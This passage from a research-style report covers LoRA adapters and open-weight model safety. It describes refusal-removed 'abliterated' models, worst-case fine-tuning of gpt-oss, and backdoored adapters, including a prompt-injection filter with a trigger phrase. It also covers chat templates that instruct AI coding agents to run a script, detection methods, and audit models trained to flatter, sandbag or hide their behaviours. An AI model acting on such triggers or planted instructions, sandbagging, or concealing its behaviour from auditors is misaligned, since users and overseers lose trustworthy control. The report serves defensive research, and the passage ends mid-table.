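A complete ban also removes legitimate models. Two of the deleted models that 404 Media found on Hugging Face depicted Vladimir Putin, and people could use them for satire. An actor might want an adapter of his own face for a film, or a family might want one for birthday cards. Adapters for a painting style, a type of clothing or an invented character needn't imitate anyone, and Civitai's ban on likenesses didn't cover them. They make up much of the demand on these sites, and fictional characters alone accounted for 30% of the bounties Ghosh's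 team studied. Some raise copyright problems instead, and Wang's team put 9,065 of the models they found in that category.

A rule based on consent would allow more of these uses, though satire would need an exception because its targets rarely agree to it. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hubs could require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person. Civitai said in May 2025 that it was working with partners on standards for verifying consent, which might allow some likeness models to return.

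Verification would have to involve the person depicted, because an uploader's word isn't enough. In three of the bounties Ghosh and colleagues examined, the requester claimed to want a model of themselves. In a fourth, other users questioned the ethics of the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was their wife. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm that or object.

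## Adapters that remove refusals and adapters that restore them

Light fine-tuning can remove the refusals of an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). An adapter can store that change, but people mostly share complete copies of the edited model. Researchers have also trained adapters to make a model refuse more reliably.

### Thousands of models that don't refuse

More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration" that uploaders use for models they have edited to stop refusing. Most of these are whole models rather than adapters. It is often impossible to tell from the files whether an adapter was used to make them, because merging an adapter into its base model leaves an ordinary set of weights.

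The figure is also a poor count of distinct models, because several people may edit the same original and others then upload compressed copies for smaller computers, each with its own page. Searching for one word also misses models that uploaders describe differently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. That count used tags rather than names, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth.

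Some models that rarely refuse are not labelled as uncensored. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, looked for them by linking models on Hugging Face to the models and datasets they came from, then using a few known cases to predict which others were uncensored. It flagged Nous-Capybara-7B-V1.9 as likely uncensored, though nothing in the model's name indicates this. The model came from a base model without safety training and three datasets from which refusals and similar content had been deliberately removed.

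A label doesn't prove that the editing worked. One uploader claims that an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, but that figure comes from the uploader's own test. Anyone who downloads such a model is also trusting a stranger not to have added a backdoor.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model without refusals wasn't necessarily designed for either. In early October 2026 the company removed a GLM-5.3 model whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up others with similar descriptions and didn't tell Stokel-Walker why. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, defends the practice, saying it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University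 of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove refusals themselves, but objects to a popular site making the edited models available to everyone.

The danger of removing a model's refusals depends on what the model can do without them. A model that agrees to help with an attack but gives useless instructions is much less dangerous than one that gives useful ones.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

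In August 2025, before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it. Developers of open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe prompts, which reveals little about what a model can do after someone changes it. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training software and tested fine-tuning in general, not adapters specifically.

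They first made a version that refused almost no unsafe prompts and scored about as well as before on general benchmarks. They then trained for skill on biology tasks with a web browser and on "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the fine-tuned model's improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and to browsing. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20%. Some of that ability must already have been in the released model, so its zero didn't measure its knowledge. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where refusals weren't the obstacle, even after training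 aimed at that skill.

The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training raised its score on professional-level challenges only slightly, within the margin of error. Most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Every model in the comparison scored 0% without hints in simulated networks that required chaining several steps together.

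The team compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, did worse on the other three, and never beat o3 at cybersecurity. On four biology tests from outside OpenAI, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below "High" capability in both fields. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI then released the weights.

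Part of the case for release was that other open models already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The team didn't fine-tune those models for harm. They would probably have scored higher if it had, which makes gpt-oss's contribution look smaller. But any developer can use this argument, and if each release is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

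### How far the result applies to newer models

The test shows that gpt-oss was below a particular threshold in 2025, but not whether open models in late 2026 still are. Open models have clearly improved at cybersecurity since then. After Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released only four months earlier.

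GLM-5.3 followed that summer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells competing closed models. However, CAISI's separate assessment also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking. Stokel-Walker, citing Anthropic's research, reports that the model produced working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. After the researchers removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in another set of tests.

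Removing refusals from a model like this exposes far more hacking ability than removing them from gpt-oss did. Removing them may not even be necessary, since CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed help with developing exploits. But these newer findings concern hacking and don't show how much more help open models can now give with biology. The method of OpenAI's study has aged better than the rest of it. Testing a model with its refusals removed, and again after training for skill, would be more informative for today's open models than it was for gpt-oss.

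### A safety adapter with a gate

A safety adapter is effective against harmful requests, but if it acts on every input, it also changes the answers to harmless questions. The model may get worse at mathematics or refuse to answer a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. To avoid these effects, *CLEAR* (2026) turns the adapter up only when a prompt looks dangerous.

In the usual formula for an adapter, the strength is the same for every input. CLEAR multiplies the update by a number g that depends on the prompt x:

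W = W₀ + g(x)(α/r)BA

This g is like the coefficient in task arithmetic, but a small neural network called a gate calculates it for each prompt, rather than a person setting it by hand. Its value is always between 0 and 1.

When a prompt arrives, the process has three steps:

1. The base model reads the prompt with the adapter off.
2. The gate takes the model's hidden states (the activations for the prompt's tokens) from three middle and late layers, averages them and calculates g.
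3. The model reads the prompt again with the adapter at strength g, and writes its whole answer at that setting.

CLEAR's gate takes only the prompt as input and runs once, so it can't adjust if an answer becomes harmful halfway through. It changes how the model answers, whereas IBM's safety adapter only flags risks.

The adapter has rank 8 and changes only the attention query and value matrices. The adapter and the gate are trained together on about 262,000 prompts, roughly half of them harmful. Some of the harmful prompts disguise their purpose, and some of the harmless ones sound suspicious. The adapter learns only from the harmful prompts, each paired with a safe reply such as a refusal or a redirection. The gate learns from both harmful and harmless prompts, with extra weight on the misleading ones.

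Sorting prompts correctly isn't enough, because g also sets the adapter's strength. A gate that gave harmful prompts 0.55 and harmless ones 0.45 would classify them all correctly and still apply about half the adapter to everything. Training therefore adds a penalty for each pair of one harmful and one harmless prompt:

penalty = max(0, m − (g_harmful − g_harmless))

Here m is the target gap between the two scores. With m = 0.7, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 incur no penalty, while scores of 0.55 and 0.45 incur a penalty of 0.6. Training gives the most weight to the pairs that the gate gets most wrong. In a test on Google's Gemma-2-2B, training the gate without this penalty or the extra weighting raised harmful answers from 0% to 3.25%, and refusals of harmless prompts from 9.6% to 14.4%.

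### What the gate preserves

The main experiment compared CLEAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with full fine-tuning and with an always-on adapter of the same rank. HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether each answer provided the harmful content. XSTest contains both unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe.

| | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Adapter always on | CLEAR |
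|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful completions on HarmBench | 32.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts refused | 88.5% | 94.0% | 82.5% | 92.5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 2.8% | 10.8% | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.1% | 66.3% | 66.7% | 73.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 66.8% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 63.6% |

CLEAR's gate helps preserve the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. CLEAR lost only 1.6 points on GSM8K, finishing 7.1 points above full fine-tuning and 6.7 above the always-on adapter, and it refused fewer safe prompts than either. The gate isn't what stops harmful answers, since the always-on adapter did slightly better than CLEAR on HarmBench.

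CLEAR scored lowest of the four on MMLU, which doesn't fit this account, because exam questions are harmless and the gate should have had almost no effect on them. This may be because MMLU includes subjects such as virology and computer security, where a harmless question can resemble a dangerous one. School maths problems rarely resemble dangerous questions, so GSM8K may make the gate look better than it is.

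The methods may also differ in more than the gate. All three used the same collection of prompts, but CLEAR's adapter trained only on the harmful half. If the other two also trained on the harmless half, that could explain some of their losses in maths. Testing an always-on adapter trained only on harmful prompts would separate the effect of the gate from that of the training data. The XSTest refusal rates are also rough, because the software counted an answer as a refusal only if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so an adapter that politely redirected people would look less safe than it was.

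Another safety-trained version of the same Llama model, Llama-3-8B-RR, kept more of its ability than CLEAR, scoring 76.4% on GSM8K and 66.2% on MMLU. But it still produced harmful completions for 15.5% of the HarmBench requests. CLEAR therefore loses more ability but produces fewer harmful completions, which is probably a good trade-off for a public chatbot.

The gate works better on larger models. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, its AUC for telling harmful from harmless prompts rose from 0.78 with half a billion weights to 0.96 with seven billion. CLEAR cut the largest model's harmful completions from 29% to 2% and left its GSM8K score unchanged at 82.2%. On the small Gemma model, it doubled refusals of safe prompts from 4.8% to 9.6% and lowered the GSM8K score by nearly 5 points. It is unclear whether the trend holds for the much larger open models that people now worry about.

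Training CLEAR on Llama took just over five hours on one graphics processor, about as long as full fine-tuning, but used less than half the memory. A plain adapter took a little over three hours. CLEAR's adapter and gate together have 5.5 million parameters, so a company could add them to a model it already runs and replace them when new kinds of jailbreak appear.

### Who a safety adapter protects against

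CLEAR makes most sense for a company that runs an open model for other people and wants it to refuse harmful requests. Users of such a service can't access the weights or switch off the gate, but they can look for wordings that the gate scores as safe. HarmBench uses a fixed list of requests, so it doesn't measure how well CLEAR resists someone who keeps trying. The experiments also covered only single questions, not long conversations.

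The method could also help models that start out with weak refusals. When the researchers added it to a version of Alpaca-7B, an older chat model, the model's harmful completions fell from 22.5% to 0.5%. They didn't test it on a model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed, so it isn't yet clear how well an adapter can restore them.

None of this protects an open model from the people who download it, because they can leave the adapter off and the base model will still work. In the Llama experiment, that would bring back the original 32.3%. A better gate wouldn't help, because the same people control whether it runs.

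In one of CLEAR's own robustness tests, the researchers altered Gemma's activations slightly to push it towards harmful answers. With an added defence that pulled activations back towards those typical of harmless prompts, the attack succeeded 0 to 18.4% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 31 to 54% for the always-on adapter. But an attacker who can alter activations inside a model is usually running it, and could switch off both the adapter and the defence.

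A developer could instead merge an always-on safety adapter into the weights before release, leaving no separate file to omit. That would stop someone who never changes the model, but gpt-oss also had its safety training in its weights, and Wallace's team still removed its refusals. Subtracting a harmful task vector before release would have the same weakness, because further training could restore the behaviour. Someone without the skill to undo these safeguards can download one of the thousands of models that others have already edited.

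Keeping the dangerous ability out of the model would be more robust, but OpenAI's attempt at this seems to have had little effect. OpenAI cut several sets of biology texts in gpt-oss's training data roughly in half, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. More thorough filtering might work better.

The remaining decision is whether and when to publish the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held them back for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model. That gives defenders a short head start, but the developer can't take the weights back after release. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that people can then copy the model, strip its safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. A company that offers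 a closed model can add a safety adapter for every user after discovering a problem, whereas an adapter for an open model reaches only those who choose to install it.

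## Adapters with hidden behaviour and how they are screened

An adapter can do the job its page describes and also something its uploader hasn't mentioned. The best-studied case is a backdoor, a trained behaviour that stays hidden until a particular word or phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input. Anyone who downloads an adapter can read the millions of numbers in its file, but doing so reveals neither the trigger nor its effect.

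Testing the adapter on its advertised task doesn't reveal a backdoor either. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, texts written to make an AI system ignore its instructions. Some had a backdoor that made the filter accept injections beginning with a certain phrase. On ordinary test prompts, clean and backdoored adapters were both right about 95% of the time.

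Attackers usually create a backdoor by adding a small share of doctored examples to the training data. The uploader may not know about the backdoor, because someone else may have supplied the data.

### Dangerous files and dangerous training

Some model files also pose a more familiar risk, as opening them can run malicious code. Many older adapters use Python's pickle format, which has this weakness. The newer safetensors format holds only numbers and their labels, so loading it runs no code. It does not protect against backdoors, however, because a backdoor is in the numbers. Converting a pickle file to safetensors would remove any malicious code but copy any backdoor exactly.

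Known attacks on Hugging Face users have relied on content added to model files. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious models (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). They were complete models in GGUF, a format for running models on one's own computer, and their uploaders advertised them as uncensored. Two contained a Windows program, placed after the weights, for remotely controlling a computer. The program does nothing until it is run, but the uploader later changed the chat template, the short script that prepares each message for the model. The model then began every reply with a command that would unpack and start the program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the other three had templates containing instructions for AI coding agents to download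 and run a script.

People had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, but the number of infected computers is probably much lower. The two models with the attached program account for 1,946 of the downloads, but their uploader added the command only on 26 November, the day before Düzgün published the findings.

If a model controls software, its learned behaviour can also lead it to run malicious code. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents do this. A safe file format protects the computer while the model loads, but not from what the model does afterwards.

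### Probing an adapter with test inputs

One way to look for a backdoor is to run the adapter on inputs that might set it off. The tester doesn't know the trigger, so Lelle used 21 phrases that an attacker might choose, such as citations of technical standards, rare word sequences and claims of authority. He put each phrase in front of known injections and measured how often the filter accepted them. Two numbers summarise the results:

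average = mean acceptance rate over all the phrases

gap = highest acceptance rate − average

A clean adapter accepted at most 2% of the injections after any phrase, so its average acceptance rate and the gap between its highest and average rates were both close to zero. An adapter with a strong backdoor accepted all of the injections after the most effective phrase and 30% on average across phrases, a gap of 70 points. The gap is useful for detecting a backdoor that responds to one phrase, and the average for detecting one that responds to many.

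The main test used 34 adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 4 clean and 30 backdoored. The trigger was a citation of one particular RFC, a type of numbered document used to define internet standards. It worked about a third of the time in the weakest group of adapters and 94% of the time in the strongest. Lelle set each cut-off just high enough to avoid flagging any of the four clean adapters.

| Phrases used for testing | Backdoors caught by the gap | Backdoors caught by the average |
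|---|---|---|
| The trigger, other RFC citations and unrelated phrases | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| The same without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| No RFC citations at all | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

The tester didn't need the exact trigger because similar phrases also activated the backdoor. A strongly backdoored adapter accepted 96% of injections after RFC citations that weren't in its training data, but only 17% after citations of other standards written in the same form. All the adapters missed in the last row had weak backdoors.

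How far a backdoor spreads depends on the trigger and the model. A backdoor with a trigger made of common English words didn't spread to any other kind of phrase, and the gap failed completely when the test phrases included nothing similar to the trigger. On a small Llama model, an adapter trained with the RFC trigger responded to almost any phrase that began with the trigger's first word, "per". A tester therefore has to cover many possible triggers, and probing may catch less than the 83 to 87% in the last row.

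The lack of false alarms is also weak evidence, because Lelle chose the cut-offs using the same four clean adapters. Even if the cut-offs had been fixed in advance, zero false alarms among four clean adapters would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 50%. More encouragingly, the gap's cut-off also worked unchanged on the larger Qwen 2.5 7B. The one clean adapter in that test scored 0.016, below the cut-off of 0.025, and six backdoored ones scored between 0.38 and 0.85.

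The filter was easy to test because the tester knew what a bad output would be, but a chatbot's bad output could be almost anything. Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Models already respond to countless harmless triggers, such as a request to answer in Spanish, so a search for any phrase that changes behaviour would mostly find those.

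Hughes's team trained a few hundred backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion weights, and tested ways of finding the triggers when the backdoor's purpose is known. For backdoors that switch off refusals, they tried thousands of words from the model's vocabulary as possible triggers. The real trigger often scored highly, but so did many other words, because the training had made the models easier to jailbreak in general. A search guided by the model's gradients found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. Adding a measure based on second derivatives raised the success rate to 42%. In this benchmark, it was much easier to detect that something was wrong with a model than to identify the problem.

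### Looking for signs in the weights

Weight analysis doesn't require guessing a backdoor's trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, point out that developers often publish weights without the training data, and that no set of test inputs can cover every unknown backdoor. But a backdoor has to change the weights, and that change might be recognisable.

Lelle looked for signs of a backdoor in the sizes of the updates. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changed, he calculated the typical size of an entry in BA, then measured how much this size varied across the matrices. The variation separated all 30 backdoored adapters, including those that probing had missed, from the 4 clean ones, and took less than a second to compute.

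The highest clean value was 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest backdoored value was 1.062 × 10⁻⁴, a gap only about a third as wide as the spread among the four clean adapters. Lelle had also picked this measure as the best of 19 on the same 34 adapters. Aharon and colleagues check the declared base model and total update size to find mismatched or nearly empty adapters, and these checks would not detect a difference like this.

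On Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUC for telling backdoored adapters from clean ones fell from 1.00 to 0.65, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. None of the related measures exceeded 0.70, because the random seed affected the weights more than the backdoor did. Even on the smaller model, the cut-off for rank-16 adapters caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. Anyone using this method would need to train clean adapters as a baseline for each base model and rank, and preferably for each kind of task.

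### Singular values and training objectives

More detailed methods look at the structure of an update as well as its size. They use singular value decomposition, the usual method for compressing merged adapters, to write the update as a sum of rank-1 pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

In each piece, v is the input direction, u is the output direction, and the singular value σ is the piece's strength. The pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest, and a rank-8 adapter has at most eight nonzero singular values.

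Two updates of the same size can have different singular values. For example, an update with singular values 5 and 0 and one with 4 and 3 both have a size of 5, since √(4² + 3²) = 5. The first is concentrated in one direction, while the second is spread over two. One measure of this spread is the stable rank, the squared size divided by the square of the largest singular value. It is 1 for the first update and 25/16, or about 1.6, for the second.

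Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, tested whether such measurements reveal what an adapter was trained to do. These adapters had no triggers, so any bad behaviour could appear in response to ordinary prompts. Paul made 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct:

- 10 "healthy" adapters learned from good answers by supervised fine-tuning.
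- 8 learned to prefer harmful answers over harmless ones, by direct preference optimisation (DPO).
- 6 learned to prefer unhelpful answers over helpful ones, also by DPO.
- 10 came from steering vectors that Paul converted directly into adapter matrices, without training.
- 4 were left over from an earlier trial.

For every adapted matrix, Paul measured the size of the update, the distribution of its singular values, and how closely its main output directions matched those of an average healthy adapter. Paul then trained a simple classifier on these measurements to tell the groups apart.

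The classifier separated healthy adapters from the rest with an AUC of 1.00, and did equally well in all six pairwise comparisons between groups. But the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the others from DPO or steering vectors, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the training method instead of harmful training. There were no healthy adapters trained by DPO to test this.

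The comparison between harmful and unhelpful adapters is fairer, because they differed only in their training data. Size was useless for telling them apart, since it mostly reflected the length of training. Most of the information was in the directions. But the test set for this comparison had only five adapters, and all the DPO adapters used the same random seed, so those in the test set probably closely resembled those the classifier was trained on.

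Paul then gave the models 330 harmful requests. Healthy adapters complied with 11.2% on average, those trained to be unhelpful with 15.3%, and those trained to be harmful with 26.6%. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. This overstates how well the score predicts compliance, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1 and mainly separated healthy adapters from DPO ones. Among the adapters trained to be harmful, update size correlated almost perfectly with harmful compliance, but using this requires already knowing which kind of adapter it is.

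The classifier, trained only on healthy and DPO adapters, failed on adapters made from steering vectors. It gave every one of them a lower risk score than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul warns that such a monitor would pass these adapters as safe. However, they were a poor test because they made the model produce repetitive nonsense, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. It is unclear whether the classifier would miss a working adapter made by an unfamiliar method.

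*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports better results for singular values. The team calculated five statistics for each of the four kinds of attention matrix and trained a classifier on these 20 numbers. On Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 3 billion weights, it correctly identified every backdoored adapter in a test set it hadn't seen. Lelle, however, found that the concentration of singular values was barely better than guessing, and his backdoors showed up more in the MLP matrices than in attention. Each detector may depend on how one team made its backdoors, so a fair test would use adapters made by somebody else.

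### Comparing the two on the same adapters

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) tried both kinds of screening on backdoored versions of Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model. When a trigger was present, these versions wrote code that sent web requests to the wrong address. A script listed the vocabulary words that the weight changes affected most, and a language model read this one-page list along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

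Among fully fine-tuned models, the reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut then replaced the list with a page from a simple behavioural test, which ran the original and adapted models on six ordinary tasks and listed the words the adapter had made more likely. With that page, the same reader flagged 41 of the 48.

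The behavioural test succeeded without knowledge of the trigger, apparently because the training had also made the wrong address slightly more likely on ordinary tasks. The result is also a partial answer to the argument that a defender must know the backdoor's purpose, because Bulut's reader was given only a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to change and looked for any other change. On full fine-tunes, the reader flagged only 1 of the 47 models when the description said that the change of address was intended. But the wrong address was a distinctive word, and the reader might miss a subtler change. When Bulut altered only one character of the address, the reader found none of 12 backdoored full fine-tunes from their weights.

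Even a small false-alarm rate would be a problem on a public hub. Suppose 100 of 100,000 adapters have backdoors, and a detector is as accurate as Bulut's was on full fine-tuning. It would flag about 85 of the backdoored adapters along with about 2,200 clean ones, so someone would have to examine about 27 adapters for every backdoor found. Lelle suggests using weights to pick out suspicious adapters, then probing them. The security company CrowdStrike has also developed a two-stage approach, described in *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026).

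### Trying to switch a backdoor off

If screening can't settle whether a model has a backdoor, a user might try to disable any backdoor it may have. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this in *Ghost Hunt* by steering the activations of 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion weights. They wanted a steering direction that a user could find without knowing the trigger, so they built one from six generic questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoored models.

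Steering along that direction did no better than steering along random ones. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block the trigger instead. Harabor's team also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

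The failure is consistent with the earlier work, because a direction can help detect a backdoor without controlling it. Similarly, Hughes's team found that backdoors that switched off refusals left the direction models use for refusing requests almost unchanged in most models.

Lelle did disable a backdoor by replacing activations instead of steering them. He ran a clean adapter and a backdoored one on the same 30 injections with the trigger, and copied the outputs of one MLP matrix in four neighbouring layers from the clean run to the backdoored run. The share of injections accepted fell from 73% to 3%. This helps locate the backdoor, but it isn't a practical remedy, because anyone with a clean adapter for the same task could use that instead.

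Finding the trigger for a known bad behaviour is also difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained steering vectors to produce the behaviour and examined them for clues to the trigger. They recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

A more promising option is to leave the backdoor in place and reject inputs that trigger it. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the r numbers that the adapter matrix A produces at about 5% of the places where the adapter acts, and rejects an input if it makes a few of these numbers unusually large compared with the rest. It stopped 98.49% of a standard set of backdoor attacks. The method needs A's output, so it stops working if a user merges the adapter into the base model.

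### Adapters that are harmless alone

Some effects appear only when two adapters are combined. In *LoRango* (2026), pairs of image adapters produced a hidden effect in about 98% of images when used together, but in at most 4.6% when each adapter was used alone.

Because neural networks are nonlinear, a hub that checks each upload separately can't rule out hidden behaviour that appears only when adapters are combined. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. The 958 Llama adapters that Liu's team collected from Hugging Face would form 458,403 pairs and about 146 million groups of three. A user who has already chosen some adapters needs to test only that combination, at the strengths they will use.

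### Laboratory backdoors and real attackers

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments, often crudely. Hughes's team found that their backdoored models were easier to jailbreak than normal models, and that scores on a truthfulness test changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. A careful attacker would try to avoid such side effects, and a detector that relies on them might then fail. Bulut didn't test an attacker who knew about the screening method. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that a defence designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely works against attacks at another.

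Nobody knows how many public adapters have learned backdoors. Düzgün's scan found malicious chat templates and programs hidden in model files, but such a scan wouldn't find a behaviour stored in the weights. The attacks it found required no training, and they may remain easier than training a backdoor as long as people run downloaded files without checking them.

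## Introspection adapters: making a model describe what it was trained to do

Screening an adapter with test phrases requires guessing what might trigger a hidden behaviour, and measuring its singular values shows at most that it looks unusual. Asking the model would be simpler. *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025) showed that this sometimes works. For example, models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-takers. But such answers are unreliable; in later tests on Qwen3 models, fewer than one in ten correctly described a trained behaviour.

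In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter that makes fine-tuned models much better at describing what they were trained to do. A user attaches it to a fine-tuned model and asks whether the model has any unusual habits. The training examples were hundreds of behaviour adapters for the same base model.

### How the method works

In ordinary supervised training, an example is a question with the right answer. Here it also includes a whole fine-tuned model, and the right answer is a sentence about how that model behaves. Nobody had reliable descriptions of hundreds of existing models, so Shenoy's team made their own:

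1. They chose a behaviour, such as playing down fire risks, and told a model to follow it. A second model discarded the answers that didn't show the behaviour.
2. They trained a behaviour adapter on the remaining answers.
3. They wrote a first-person description of the behaviour, for example "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead".
4. After doing this for all the behaviours, they trained one introspection adapter across all the resulting models.

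The details varied by category. Most of the work used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the base model.

| Category | Behaviour adapters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when fixing spelling |
| Heuristics | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
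| Benign roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Obscured harm | 56 | Encourages unhealthy dependence, alongside harmless quirks |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers maths questions correctly only with a password |

In step 4, each adapted matrix is a sum of three parts:

W = W₀ + ΔWᵢ + ΔW_int

W₀ is the base model's matrix, ΔWᵢ is the update from behaviour adapter i, and ΔW_int is the update from the introspection adapter. At each training step, the software picks several behaviour adapters, prompts each resulting model with a few general questions, and adjusts ΔW_int to make the correct descriptions more likely, while keeping W₀ and ΔWᵢ fixed.

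ΔW_int is the same for every model, and the questions don't name the behaviour. The model that plays down fire risks and the one that mentions tidal pools differ only in ΔWᵢ, so the introspection adapter can produce the right description for each only by responding to the effects of ΔWᵢ.

This first stage, supervised fine-tuning on correct descriptions, teaches the model to name a specific behaviour instead of giving a stock phrase about being helpful, but the answer may still be wrong. A second stage uses direct preference optimisation to favour accurate reports over invented ones. The team held out a tenth of the behaviours from the first stage, collected the introspection adapter's answers about them, and had a judge model score each answer from 1 to 10. They then paired answers that scored at least 7 with answers that scored at least 2 points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the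 better one. Other pairs combined the true description with a description of an unrelated behaviour. The second stage raised the share of correct answers in every category tested, with some of the largest gains on models trained to hide what they had learned.

### Testing it on AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models to compare ways of finding hidden behaviour. The main set is based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each model has one of 14 behaviours. For instance, one model always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback but treats everyone else normally.

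The team taught each behaviour in two ways. Half the models were trained on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The others were trained on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that, after this training, the conversation-trained models described their hidden behaviour on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained models on about 51%.

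To make the models harder to audit, the team used an automated system to draw out such confessions, had another model edit the revealing parts out of the answers, and trained on the results. For half the models, they used a stricter method called KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which also penalises the original confessions. Confession rates then fell to about 1% for conversation-trained models and 2% for document-trained ones. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models. Each is a sum of two adapters, one for the behaviour and one for the concealment.

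An AI agent then investigates each model. It can always chat with the model, and researchers can give it an extra tool. The agent then makes ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run succeeds if a judge model marks any of them as correct. The agent repeats this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads or changes activations. Shenoy and colleagues therefore describe their adapter as the state of the art on AuditBench.

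The lead may be smaller than that suggests. A later version of the AuditBench paper reports new results for the other tools but doesn't include the introspection adapter.

| Extra tool | What it does | Success |
|---|---|---|
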